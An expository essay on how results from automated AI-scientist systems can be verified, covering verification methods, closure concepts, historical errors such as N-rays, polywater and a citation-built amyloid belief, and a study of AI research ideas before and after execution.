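# Automated science and AI peer review without laboratory contact

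## What can show an automated research result to be wrong

Automated science is the use of machines to choose a question, design a test, run it, interpret the outcome and write it up, which scientists otherwise do themselves. An early landmark was Adam, a laboratory-based "robot scientist" for studying yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, picked experiments that would separate them, ran those experiments with robotic equipment, and used the data to revise the probability of each hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

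Most of the newer systems start from a language model instead. A language model is a computer program that learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and that writes by making such predictions one small piece at a time. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and the software around it lets it search the web, run programs or send orders to laboratory equipment. An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries out several stages of research, from hypothesis to written paper, with little or no human help. (King uses the name more strictly, for machines that also revise their hypotheses after experiments. The looser sense is common.)

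Automated research systems produce candidate results faster than anyone can check them. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that verifying discoveries now limits the field more than producing them does.

### The research cycle

A full run has five steps. The model first proposes hypotheses within a given field, and a search of published papers removes those too close to existing work. The system then tests a hypothesis, which for most systems means writing a program and running it. Next, the model interprets the resulting numbers and plots. It then writes the paper from its notes and adds citations. Finally, a language model, sometimes the same one, reviews the manuscript by scoring it and listing its faults. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues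 (2026) automated all five steps for machine learning, which they chose because its experiments typically run entirely on a computer.

An error can enter at any step, and later steps tend to carry it along. The analysis is a weak point. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, warns that models tend to read a signal into errors and to be too optimistic about mediocre results. It recommends going back to the raw data and setting aside the model's interpretation. A bad analysis produces an ungrounded conclusion, which is a finding that reads just like a sound one but is not supported by the data, code or experiment behind it.

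### Six kinds of check

Checks on a claim differ in how much they draw on information outside the text that states it. A review by another language model draws on the least, because the model has only the manuscript and its own training. That can be enough to catch a wrong step in an argument. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, a system in which one stage proposes errors in a piece of mathematics and another tests whether each is real. In mathematical papers, it found errors that human experts confirmed. But a model cannot reliably catch a mistake that it shares with the model that wrote the paper. When judges tend to be wrong about the same cases, a problem called correlated error, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A model can also write fluent criticism without reading closely. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires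 Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a controlled test by Dycke and Gurevych which indicated that automatic reviewers can be largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

A literature search checks a result against the published record. It can reveal that an idea is not new or that a reference does not exist, but it cannot catch a false conclusion that rests on real references. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* that citation checks "verify references rather than claims". Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from medicine in *Autonomous Research Agents*, where an explanation of a chest X-ray can point to a real opacity in the image and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

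Running code on data produces output that nobody wrote, and checking a paper against that output can catch a number that no run produced. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI scientist system of the same name, whose writing component must tag each numerical claim with its source, often a line in the experiment log. A checking component then compares the number with the text within three lines of that source, allowing for harmless mismatches such as a percentage against a fraction. This kind of check misses a right number from a wrong mechanism. Ding and colleagues point out that a formula may predict measurements that were not used to fit it and still be only one of many formulas that agree with the sample. The code has not tested the further claim that the formula is a law of nature.

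Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from stated axioms and earlier results. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a proof assistant accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof came from a mathematician working with an AI, and no human had yet written it out.

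A proof assistant catches gaps in an argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* also describes a sixty-page manuscript whose author rebuilt the argument in Lean on a reviewer's advice. The author could not complete one step and, after isolating it, saw that the manuscript contained no proof of it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a stranger case. ChatGPT drafted a proof, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving tool from the company Harmonic, produced a complete formal version. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that the draft was wrong, because a mapping that had to send different inputs to different outputs did not. When they translated the formal proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had used a different mapping that did work.

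A proof assistant cannot detect that a correct proof proves the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in formal language, uses the word "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. The intended statement can be unclear even before anyone formalizes it, as happened with Erdős Problem 728. The problem's wording on the public list was vague, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI solution settled one version without anyone being sure Erdős had meant that one. In January 2026, further AI runs settled the version that forum participants had by then identified as the real problem.

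*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Lean would reject the broken proofs among them, but it would accept a valid proof that answered a different question from the one intended.

A physical experiment tests a prediction outside the computer and can show that it is wrong. Ding and colleagues describe laboratories that search automatically for better thin films. If the model predicts a conductive film and the instrument measures otherwise, the system discards that candidate, however confident the prediction was. But the experiment does not show why something worked. A system can follow a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and explain it with a mechanism that no evidence supports. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that the measurement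 also needs care, because a change in the signal may come from the specimen, from drift in the apparatus or from the act of measuring.

Replication by others is the check farthest from the original text. It catches results that depended on one group's equipment, software or luck, but misses errors the groups share. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes a scale of trust for computational results, whose top level requires independent parties to attest publicly that they regenerated the result with several AI agents. It warns that corrupt observations, conceptual misunderstandings and identical bugs can remain even at that level. Repeating an experiment is a stronger test than regenerating an analysis because it supplies new observations, but it would still miss a misconception that both laboratories hold.

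A check further removed from the text is not necessarily stronger. Ding and colleagues instead rank checks by whether passing entails that the claim is true and whether a system could pass without being right. Their eight-tier list puts the proof assistant first, executable tests second, physical instruments and simulators together in third, and a model's own judgment last. They assign a tier to each claim rather than to the system as a whole. For example, follow-up observation may confirm an AI system's choice of telescope target while nothing checks its reading of the spectrum. The risk is that readers will trust the unchecked reading because the choice of target was confirmed.

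### Two situations without a laboratory

A laboratory would therefore add nothing in mathematics and much of computing, where proof or code is the proper test of a result. In biology, chemistry and most of physics, proof or code is not the proper test, so a system that works only on a computer leaves open whether its result is right.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a workflow was built and executed correctly, from validation, which checks whether its result corresponds to physical reality. A machine can do much of the verification anywhere, but validation in the physical sciences requires measurement, and simulation is a poor substitute. They think this is why autonomous systems have made their best-supported claims to discovery in mathematics and computing, where a machine can check the answer. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) similarly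 separates observations that a system generates internally from those that an external process returns. Literature synthesis, simulation and outcome forecasts are all internal, and their outputs "remain predictions" however many of them agree.

Machine learning research belongs mostly with computing, because the program under study can be run. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) considers stronger automation more defensible there, since experiments are cheap and feedback is fast, but warns that automatic tuning followed by automatic writing may be mistaken for theory. For the laboratory sciences, it proposes that authors state which stage a claim has reached: computational candidate, support in the test tube, independent replication, causal mechanism, or a claim about practical use. A drug that a model has only proposed remains a computational candidate even if ten more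 models endorse it.

### Workflow, scientific and experimental closure

Descriptions of AI scientist systems often say that the system "closes the loop". Wang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of this phrase, workflow closure and scientific closure. A system has workflow closure when it completes the whole research cycle by itself and judges its results with its own evaluators. Scientific closure concerns the standing of the results and requires three things. The output must be judged against several aims that cannot be reduced to one score, something functionally different from the system that produced it must check it, and a research community must be able to contest it, reuse it and build on it.

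Workflow closure does not imply scientific closure, because each of those conditions has an easier internal substitute, and a loop designed to run unattended favours the substitutes. A single number can stand in for many aims, so that the system can keep a change when the number rises and undo it when the number falls. A sibling model can stand in for the independent judge, and a finished manuscript can stand in for the field's reception of the work. The cycle can then finish without any outside check. None of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues audited had fully overcome any of the three substitutions.

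Wang and colleagues accept that outside validation is too slow and too hard to scale for every iteration, so they ask for it only at the points where a claim gains standing. They also accept that a varied panel of models can reduce correlated error, but the panel's independence needs demonstrating because models that share training data or a benchmark culture can share blind spots. Human science also relies on proxies and imperfect review, but in their view it moves more slowly because ideas must pass through separate laboratories, methods and rival groups before they are accepted. An automated loop can compress all of that into one optimised process.

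Experimental closure is a narrower notion, which holds when a physical experiment can overturn the claim and the result decides what the system does next. Wang and colleagues do not use the term, but two of their contrast cases come close to it. Latent-Y designs antibodies and Robin looks for drugs, and both include laboratory tests in their cycle. In Robin, a candidate molecule counts as validated only after an assay confirms it.

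Loops validated by physical experiment are rare in the computing-centred literature that Ding and colleagues coded. Nine of 24 runnable systems had a closed loop. Seven of those relied on mechanical re-runs, and for one the only evidence of closure was its developers' claim. The other, a materials system called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, was validated by physical experiment.

A research loop that includes an experiment can still fail. Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure in the laboratory loop. Operational closure means that the robot carried out the experiment as planned, epistemic closure means that the outcome changed a belief or the choice of what to test next, and evidential closure means that the records are good enough to support the claim. A robot might mix the right powders and use the reading to choose the next recipe, yet the record might lack the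 calibration or independent confirmation that a claim about a new material needs. Experimental closure also doesn't guarantee scientific closure. A laboratory that automatically maximises one measured property tests that property against nature, but there may be no check on whether the property matters. A theorem can reach scientific closure without an experiment.

### Gates and comments

The timing of a check also matters. A gate is a check that a result must pass before the system may treat it as established. A comment arrives afterwards and changes nothing in the run, even if it is right. The human reviewers who scored papers by The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues' system, at a conference workshop supplied comments. Wang and colleagues say that adding an outside checker is not enough unless its output gates the loop.

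The reason is accumulation. An AI scientist system builds on its own earlier results, so a false one that gets in becomes a premise. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes what happens when a fast generator meets a weak verifier: false lemmas pile up in the store of accepted facts and ruin the run. The remedy it proposes is a deliberately lopsided gate. For a solution $y$, the verifier should maximise

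$$\Pr[\text{Reject} \mid y \text{ invalid}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[\text{Reject} \mid y \text{ valid}] \leq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. In words, it should stop as many wrong solutions as possible while losing hardly any right ones.

Checks can stop an unsupported result from advancing in several ways. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for economic theory, runs each important claim through a checklist that starts with the test requiring the least work, so that little effort goes into claims that fail early. It keeps claims that have not passed in a ledger of open claims. BLAZE, a research system that Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, returns a project to an earlier stage when objections are unresolved or evidence is thin. *ScientistOne* automatically drops any claim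 that its writing component has marked as unsourced.

*ScientistOne* checks a citation by first confirming that the reference exists and then asking a language model, once, whether the abstract of the cited work supports the sentence. A citation can fail this check, but the second step is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports that stronger verification did not yield better discoveries in a preregistered test across two domains. The test kept the proposing model fixed and varied only the strength of the verifier. The verifiers were programs that checked constraints exactly, so noisy judgment could not explain the result. Post hoc evidence, which deserves less weight, suggested that discovery quality depended instead on the mix of proposals in the pool.

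## N-rays, polywater and a belief built from citations

Scientists confirmed one another's errors long before they had research software. The physicists who believed in N-rays and the chemists who believed in polywater worked constantly in laboratories. A third belief, about a muscle disease, spread mainly through papers that contained no data on the question, which makes it the closest historical match to automated research that works only from text.

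### N-rays, 1903 to 1904

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy in France, was trying to find out whether X-rays are polarised, that is, whether they vibrate in a preferred direction. Röntgen had discovered X-rays just over seven years earlier, and nobody was yet sure what they were. Blondlot was well equipped for the problem. Martins's historical study of the affair, *Os "Raios N" de René Blondlot*, reports that Blondlot had measured the speed of radio waves at 298,000 kilometres per second, close to the speed of light, and had won two prizes from the French Academy of Sciences.

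Blondlot's detector was a very small electric spark. If X-rays were polarised, the spark should glow more brightly with its gap turned one way than another, and that is what he saw. He then found that a quartz prism bent the rays. Since prisms did not seem to bend X-rays, he concluded in March 1903 that the spark was responding to something new, and he later named it the N-ray after his city, Nancy. Blondlot (1905), in *"N" Rays*, an English edition of his papers, reports that the rays came from gas lamps, the sun and hardened steel, and that they passed through aluminium, wood and black paper but not through wet cigarette paper.

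In nearly all of this work, observers judged by eye whether a faint light had become slightly brighter. The light was either the spark or a screen coated with calcium sulphide, which glows weakly in the dark after exposure to daylight. Blondlot told observers to keep silent, avoid all strain and "see the source without looking at it". He warned that some people never succeed. In February 1904 he added that N-rays made a screen look brighter to someone directly in front of it, dimmer to someone looking along it, and no different to someone in between. He said it was therefore pointless to show the effect to an audience. He had also reported a second kind of ray, N₁ rays, which did the opposite. By then, brightening, dimming and no change were all consistent with the theory.

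Blondlot ran controls. When he replaced the prism with a flat plate of quartz, the effect went away, and when he put a sheet of lead in the beam, the spark faded. He also compared N-rays with heat, and found that heat brightened a screen in every direction. But he did not use blinding. He knew each time what was in the beam, so his controls could not separate the effect of a ray from the effect of expecting one.

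Blondlot also corrected himself. Rock salt seemed to block the rays until he found that his sample had merely been unpolished. He first thought the rays might be related to infrared radiation of very long wavelength, but later gave them wavelengths much shorter than those of light. However, he made every correction using the same detector. In 1902 he had used the spark to measure the speed of X-rays and got roughly the speed of light, which is correct. After discovering N-rays, he decided that he must have been measuring N-rays instead. A detector that returns what its user expects will give the right answer whenever the expectation is right, so a good track record did not show that the spark was reliable.

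Other scientists soon reported confirming the rays, including Augustin Charpentier and Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity. Ernest Bichat, a colleague at Nancy, tested which materials let them through, and H. Bagard reported that a magnetic field rotated their polarisation. Much of this work extended the discovery without testing it. Bichat's list of transparent materials, for example, assumed that the rays existed.

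Martins counts nine N-ray papers in the index of the French Academy's journal for the second half of 1903 and 53 for the first half of 1904. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), which reports on a study by the psychologist Henri Piéron, gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. Later tallies reach 300 articles by about 120 scientists.

Many others saw nothing, among them Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany and Lord Kelvin in Britain. Some believers explained this by accusing foreign critics of prejudice. The Spectator mentions a milder explanation, that only the more sensitive brains of the Latin races could make out the rays.

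Robert Wood, an American physicist at Johns Hopkins University, had also failed to see N-rays, and in September 1904 he went to watch the experiments. In *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, Hines reprints the letter Wood then sent to the journal *Nature*. In the first demonstration, a hand in the path of the rays should have dimmed the light from the spark. Wood asked the observers to call out when he put his own hand in. They got none right, and they reported the screen brightening and dimming while he held his hand still.

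The next demonstration used an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer found the bright bands by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across the spectrum, and claimed to place them to within a tenth of a millimetre, although the slit that admitted the rays was two to three millimetres wide. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the bands in the same places. The letter does not name the observer, but *September 1904*, an account by the American Physical Society (APS), identifies him as Blondlot.

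Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to work out from the screen alone which way he had turned the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. In the last demonstration, rays from a steel file held near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face easier to read. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, which still seemed to help.

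Removing the prism was a much stronger test than the left-or-right guesses. Someone guessing at random will miss three times in a row once in every eight attempts, so the failed guesses prove little by themselves. Blondlot himself said the prism bent the rays and spread them out, so without it the bands had to move or disappear, whatever N-rays were.

Blondlot's best reply was a set of photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. Wood pointed out that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 percent anyway. The operator also moved the photographic plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which image was which, and could have unintentionally exposed one image a fraction of a second longer. Wood proposed a blinded version with two identical sealed screens, one containing wet paper, which should stop N-rays, and one containing dry paper. Somebody who did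 not know which screen was in place would take a dozen or more photographs. The *Revue Scientifique*, a French journal, suggested a similar test with sealed boxes, some holding lead and some tempered steel. According to The Spectator, Blondlot refused because the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial".

The papers stopped within months. Hines cites the historian M. Nye, who found that the Academy received only one more confirming account in the following years. Wood's letter probably gets too much credit for this, since Martins shows that criticism was already strong by mid-1904, in France as well as abroad.

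Martins also argues that Blondlot made no elementary errors, and that nobody at the time could have shown from the evidence that the rays did not exist. The second point is correct, because Wood showed only that the observers' reports did not depend on the apparatus, and an undetected ray could still have existed. But those reports were the only reason anyone had to believe in N-rays, and Wood had shown they were not evidence of them.

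### Polywater, 1961 to 1973

In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a physicist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, was studying water that had condensed inside very narrow quartz tubes. Some of it had a higher boiling point and a lower freezing point than ordinary water, and was as thick as syrup. Boris Deryagin, who directed a laboratory for surface physics in Moscow, took up the work and found a faster way to make the liquid, though still in tiny amounts. His samples froze at −40 °C or below, boiled at 150 °C or above, and were 10 to 20 percent denser than water.

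Western scientists ignored the Soviet papers until Deryagin presented the work at a meeting in Nottingham in 1966. British laboratories then began making the substance, and American laboratories had joined them by 1968. The name polywater came from the theory that the water molecules had joined into a polymer. By 1969 newspapers were covering the story, and some warned of a "polywater gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

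Some laboratories reproduced Deryagin's findings and others could not. Those that succeeded had observed a real effect, unlike the people who reported seeing N-rays. The liquid in their tubes did freeze at a lower temperature than water, but they were wrong about what it was. Dissolved substances lower the freezing point of water and raise its boiling point, so contaminated water would give these readings. The researchers knew this and described at length their careful precautions against contamination, but the precautions failed.

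The successful replications were therefore weaker evidence than they looked. A laboratory that copied the procedure faithfully was liable to copy the contamination with it, which is correlated error in physical form. Each success made it more certain that the procedure yielded an odd liquid and left open whether the liquid was a new form of water. (Critics later raised a similar question about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported new materials: had it matched real measurements to the right substances?)

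Chemical analysis settled the matter. In March 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs reported that their samples consisted largely of sodium and chlorine. Rousseau then collected his own sweat after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum, the pattern of infrared light a substance absorbs, was very similar to that of polywater. Other analyses found silica and phospholipids, which are fatty molecules from living cells.

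Researchers then repeated the original procedure with thoroughly cleaned glassware and got ordinary water. Believers found this harder to dismiss than the critics' earlier analyses, which could have been of a bad batch, because removing the suspected cause had also removed the effect. In August 1973 Deryagin and his colleague N. V. Churaev wrote to *Nature* that impurities, not polymeric water molecules, accounted for the anomalous properties.

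Critics also had an argument that needed no laboratory. If polywater boiled at a higher temperature than water, it was presumably the more stable form, and the oceans should have turned into it long ago. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a less stable form can last a very long time if changing to a more stable one takes a lot of energy to start. That is why diamonds do not crumble into graphite. The physicist Richard Feynman made a version that is harder to answer, remarking that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that drank water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy released. Living things are good at getting past such barriers, but none had done so with this one. A careful reader could have strongly doubted polywater from theory alone, but it took the analyses and the clean glass to explain what was in the tubes.

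### Beta amyloid in muscle

In inclusion body myositis, muscle fibres degenerate and immune cells invade the muscle. From the early 1990s, some researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein better known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, was also produced inside patients' muscle fibres and injured those fibres. At least 200 papers came to describe this as likely or established. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated how so many people had come to believe it.

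Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 766 English-language articles that might mention beta amyloid or its precursors together with muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in inclusion body myositis. He extracted every statement about the claim and every reference cited to support those statements. He then sorted the papers into those with relevant experimental data, reviews of the disease, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data. The resulting network, complete to October 2007, contained 242 papers joined by 675 citations.

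To find out which papers the field treated as authorities, Greenberg used a method by Jon Kleinberg that resembles the ranking of web pages. It gives each paper $i$ an authority score $a_i$ and a hub score $h_i$, where

$$a_i = \sum_{j \text{ cites } i} h_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{i \text{ cites } j} a_j.$$

A paper's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the papers that cite it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the papers it cites. A computer recalculates both scores, rescaling them each time, until they settle. The ten papers with the highest authority scores all treated the claim as true, but only four contained data relevant to it. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

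Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two of the six papers came from the same laboratory as the four authorities. They reported that the precursor of beta amyloid also appeared in regenerating muscle fibres in every other muscle disease examined, which suggests that it is a sign of repair and is not specific to this disease.

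Greenberg divides what happened next into three kinds of distortion. *Citation bias* is the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. The ten papers with primary data received 214 citations, and 94 percent of these went to the four supportive ones. Researchers who wanted to justify an animal or cell model of the disease were even more selective, giving 31 of their 32 citations to the supportive papers. The leading laboratory had produced two papers that conflicted with the claim, and one of them was never cited by its own authors, who cited other primary data on beta amyloid 104 times.

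*Amplification* is the growth of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains that run from one paper to a second, from the second to a third, and so on. If $P(v)$ is the number of chains that start at paper $v$, then

$$P(v) = \sum_{u \text{ cited by } v} \bigl(1 + P(u)\bigr).$$

Suppose a review cites four data papers, and ten later papers cite only the review. Each of the ten starts five citation paths, one ending at the review and four continuing to the data papers. The ten papers therefore add fifty paths but no new data. In the real network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. By 2007 the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. A single review lay on 63 percent of all paths, and four reviews from one research group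 lay on 95 percent.

The path counts are dramatic partly because chains multiply faster than citations in any literature that has reviews, even a sound one. The 94 percent is harder to explain. It could have an innocent cause if the six neglected papers were bad, but nobody published a criticism of their data. The four supportive papers did not count how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor.

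*Invention* covers several ways in which citation creates a fact that no paper established. One laboratory had suggested that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later papers cited that suggestion when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. In total, 27 papers made claims about this order of events and supported them with 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not mention the order. Seven papers presented conference abstracts as if they were full articles, so claims entered the literature without published methods or data to support them.

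A related distortion, which Greenberg calls citation diversion, reverses the meaning of a real result. One paper found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three reviews cited it as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention, and some used the invented fact as part of their case for funding.

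To test whether bias alone could explain the field's verdict, Greenberg simulated a network in which everyone who cited the supportive data also cited the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities alongside the supportive ones. The simulation shows where authority in the network came from, but not whether beta amyloid injures muscle, and Greenberg did no experiments on that question. He also did not build a second network around a claim known to be true, which would have shown how much of this pattern is normal.

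No test had ended the belief by the end of the period his data cover. Six years after his paper, researchers were still discussing whether inflammation or degeneration came first. *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues, 2015) put inflammation first.

Hardly anyone needed to be dishonest for the belief to spread. Greenberg suggests it was an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to go along with the prevailing view whatever they know privately. Many authors may not have heard of the critical papers, because no review mentioned them. Researchers also have little to write about after a negative result, whereas they can cite a positive one in the introduction of every later paper. Software agents that build on each other's preprints could form such citation chains much faster, and they would miss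 whatever the reviews left out.

Automatic citation checks like the one in ScientistOne would catch some of this. They could flag a reference to a paper that never mentions the subject, and might detect that a "may" had become an "is". They would not detect citation bias, where each reference is real and supports the sentence but other relevant papers are left out. *Micropublications*, a proposal for recording scientific claims in machine-readable form, would link each claim through its citations to the underlying data and methods. That would expose amplification, since a reader could see that hundreds of chains end in the same four papers. Somebody would still have to search for the other six.

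### Pathological science and the experimenter's regress

In 1953 the chemist Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, gave a talk on what he called pathological science, "the science of things that aren't so". He meant work by honest researchers who drift into wishful interpretation without noticing. In his list of symptoms, the effect is barely detectable, and its size hardly depends on the strength of its cause. The researchers still claim great accuracy, and they propose theories that contradict experience. They meet criticism with excuses made up on the spot. Support rises for a while and then falls to nothing.

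N-rays were one of Langmuir's examples and fit his symptoms closely. Blondlot gave the refractive index of quartz for one kind of N-ray as 2.942, a four-digit figure that rested on judging the glow of a spark. Polywater, which came to prominence after Langmuir's death, fits less well, because a syrupy liquid is easy to notice. The amyloid belief scarcely fits, because Langmuir's symptoms concern people taking measurements, and most of the papers that spread the belief reported no measurements of the thing in question. Someone using his list to check a literature made up of reviews would probably miss the problem.

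The sociologist Harry Collins described a more general difficulty, which he called the experimenter's regress. Suppose two laboratories look for a new effect and only one finds it. Deciding which did the experiment properly requires knowing whether the effect exists, but finding that out requires a properly done experiment. Collins developed the idea from the case of Joseph Weber, who announced that he had detected gravitational waves. Weber had a technical answer to nearly every criticism, but other physicists stopped taking him seriously anyway. Collins concluded that no experiment can settle such a dispute, and that scientists get out of the regress by negotiating among themselves.

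The N-ray dispute was stuck in this regress for more than a year. When Rubens and Lummer saw nothing, believers could say the two men had the wrong eyes or the wrong technique, and they could have said the same about another failure in Berlin. Instead of attempting another replication, Wood used the believers' own apparatus and trained observers, and removed only the prism, without telling them. Nobody had to agree beforehand on what an N-ray looks like, because the believers themselves said the prism mattered. The clean-glassware experiments similarly kept Deryagin's procedure and removed only the dirt. Collins is right that argument alone could have gone on indefinitely, but these two cases count against his stronger claim that only negotiation can end it.

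Historians fairly object that hindsight selects stories like these. Three episodes famous for going wrong cannot be used to estimate how often science goes wrong. Martins recounts that after Röntgen's discovery, researchers reported invisible radiation from chalk, metals, candle flames and phosphorescent worms. Most of it was error and imagination, but the same search led to the discovery of radiation from uranium. A physicist in 1903 who dismissed every faint new ray would have dismissed radioactivity too. Blondlot's original question, whether X-rays can be polarised, was also a good one, and in 1906 Charles Barkla showed that they can.

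Scientists themselves corrected the two laboratory errors. N-rays were taken seriously for less than two years. Polywater lasted about four years in the West before Rousseau and Porto published their analysis, and its main champion eventually conceded in print. The Spectator found this reassuring in 1907, but added that accurate methods "may themselves require accurate verification". Support for the amyloid belief, by contrast, was still growing when Greenberg collected his data, although the contrary experiments had been in print for about twelve years. Nothing obliged the next author to address those experiments before publishing.

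The reassurance also depends on hindsight, since a list of corrected errors leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. One neurologist found the pattern in the amyloid literature by collecting every statement about a single claim in 242 papers and following up the references.

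## Hypotheses ranked in text and then tested

The amyloid belief became accepted because of how researchers described other papers. An AI system that chooses among its own hypotheses by how convincing they sound risks a similar mistake. To find out whether high-scoring hypotheses do better when tested, researchers have to test some low-scoring ones too.

### Research ideas before and after execution

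In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared a language model's ideas for natural language processing research with those of 49 expert researchers. The AI ideas came from a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the program retrieved relevant papers, drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Seventy-nine researchers then scored ideas without knowing where they came from, and rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel.

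Nobody had yet tried any of the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry them out in a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each writing code, running experiments and writing a short paper on the results. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers, also blind to the source, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

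The table gives average scores out of ten. "Before" means that reviewers saw only the proposal.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell by between one and two points on each measure, significantly more than those of the human ideas.

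The evidence that human ideas were better in the end is weaker. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 averages, none of the final differences between human and AI ideas was significant. When they treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. The first analysis is safer because the four or five reviews of each project are not independent. It supports the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better.

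An idea's scores before execution were also, in most cases, only weakly correlated with its scores afterward. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to become less exciting papers.

One reason for the fall is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They complained, for example, that a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

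Si and colleagues checked whether the AI ideas had been weakened by the people carrying them out. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six AI ideas were weakened because they called for human judges and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions. The people with AI ideas also worked about 19 fewer hours on average, which may have slightly weakened their projects.

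The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods had not changed. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of the whole project, or reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work more easily in a full paper.

How the program chose its ideas may also have contributed. It picked the winners of a text-based tournament from thousands of drafts, whereas the human experts had no such pool. If a judge's scores are partly error, many ideas at the top of a long list will be ones the judge overrated, and more so as the list grows. Human reviewers who share the judge's taste will overrate the same ideas until someone runs the experiments. The study did not test this explanation.

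All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models and were carried out by running programs, so the results may not hold in other fields. Far stronger models have also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so the size of the gap in 2025 is weak evidence of its size now.

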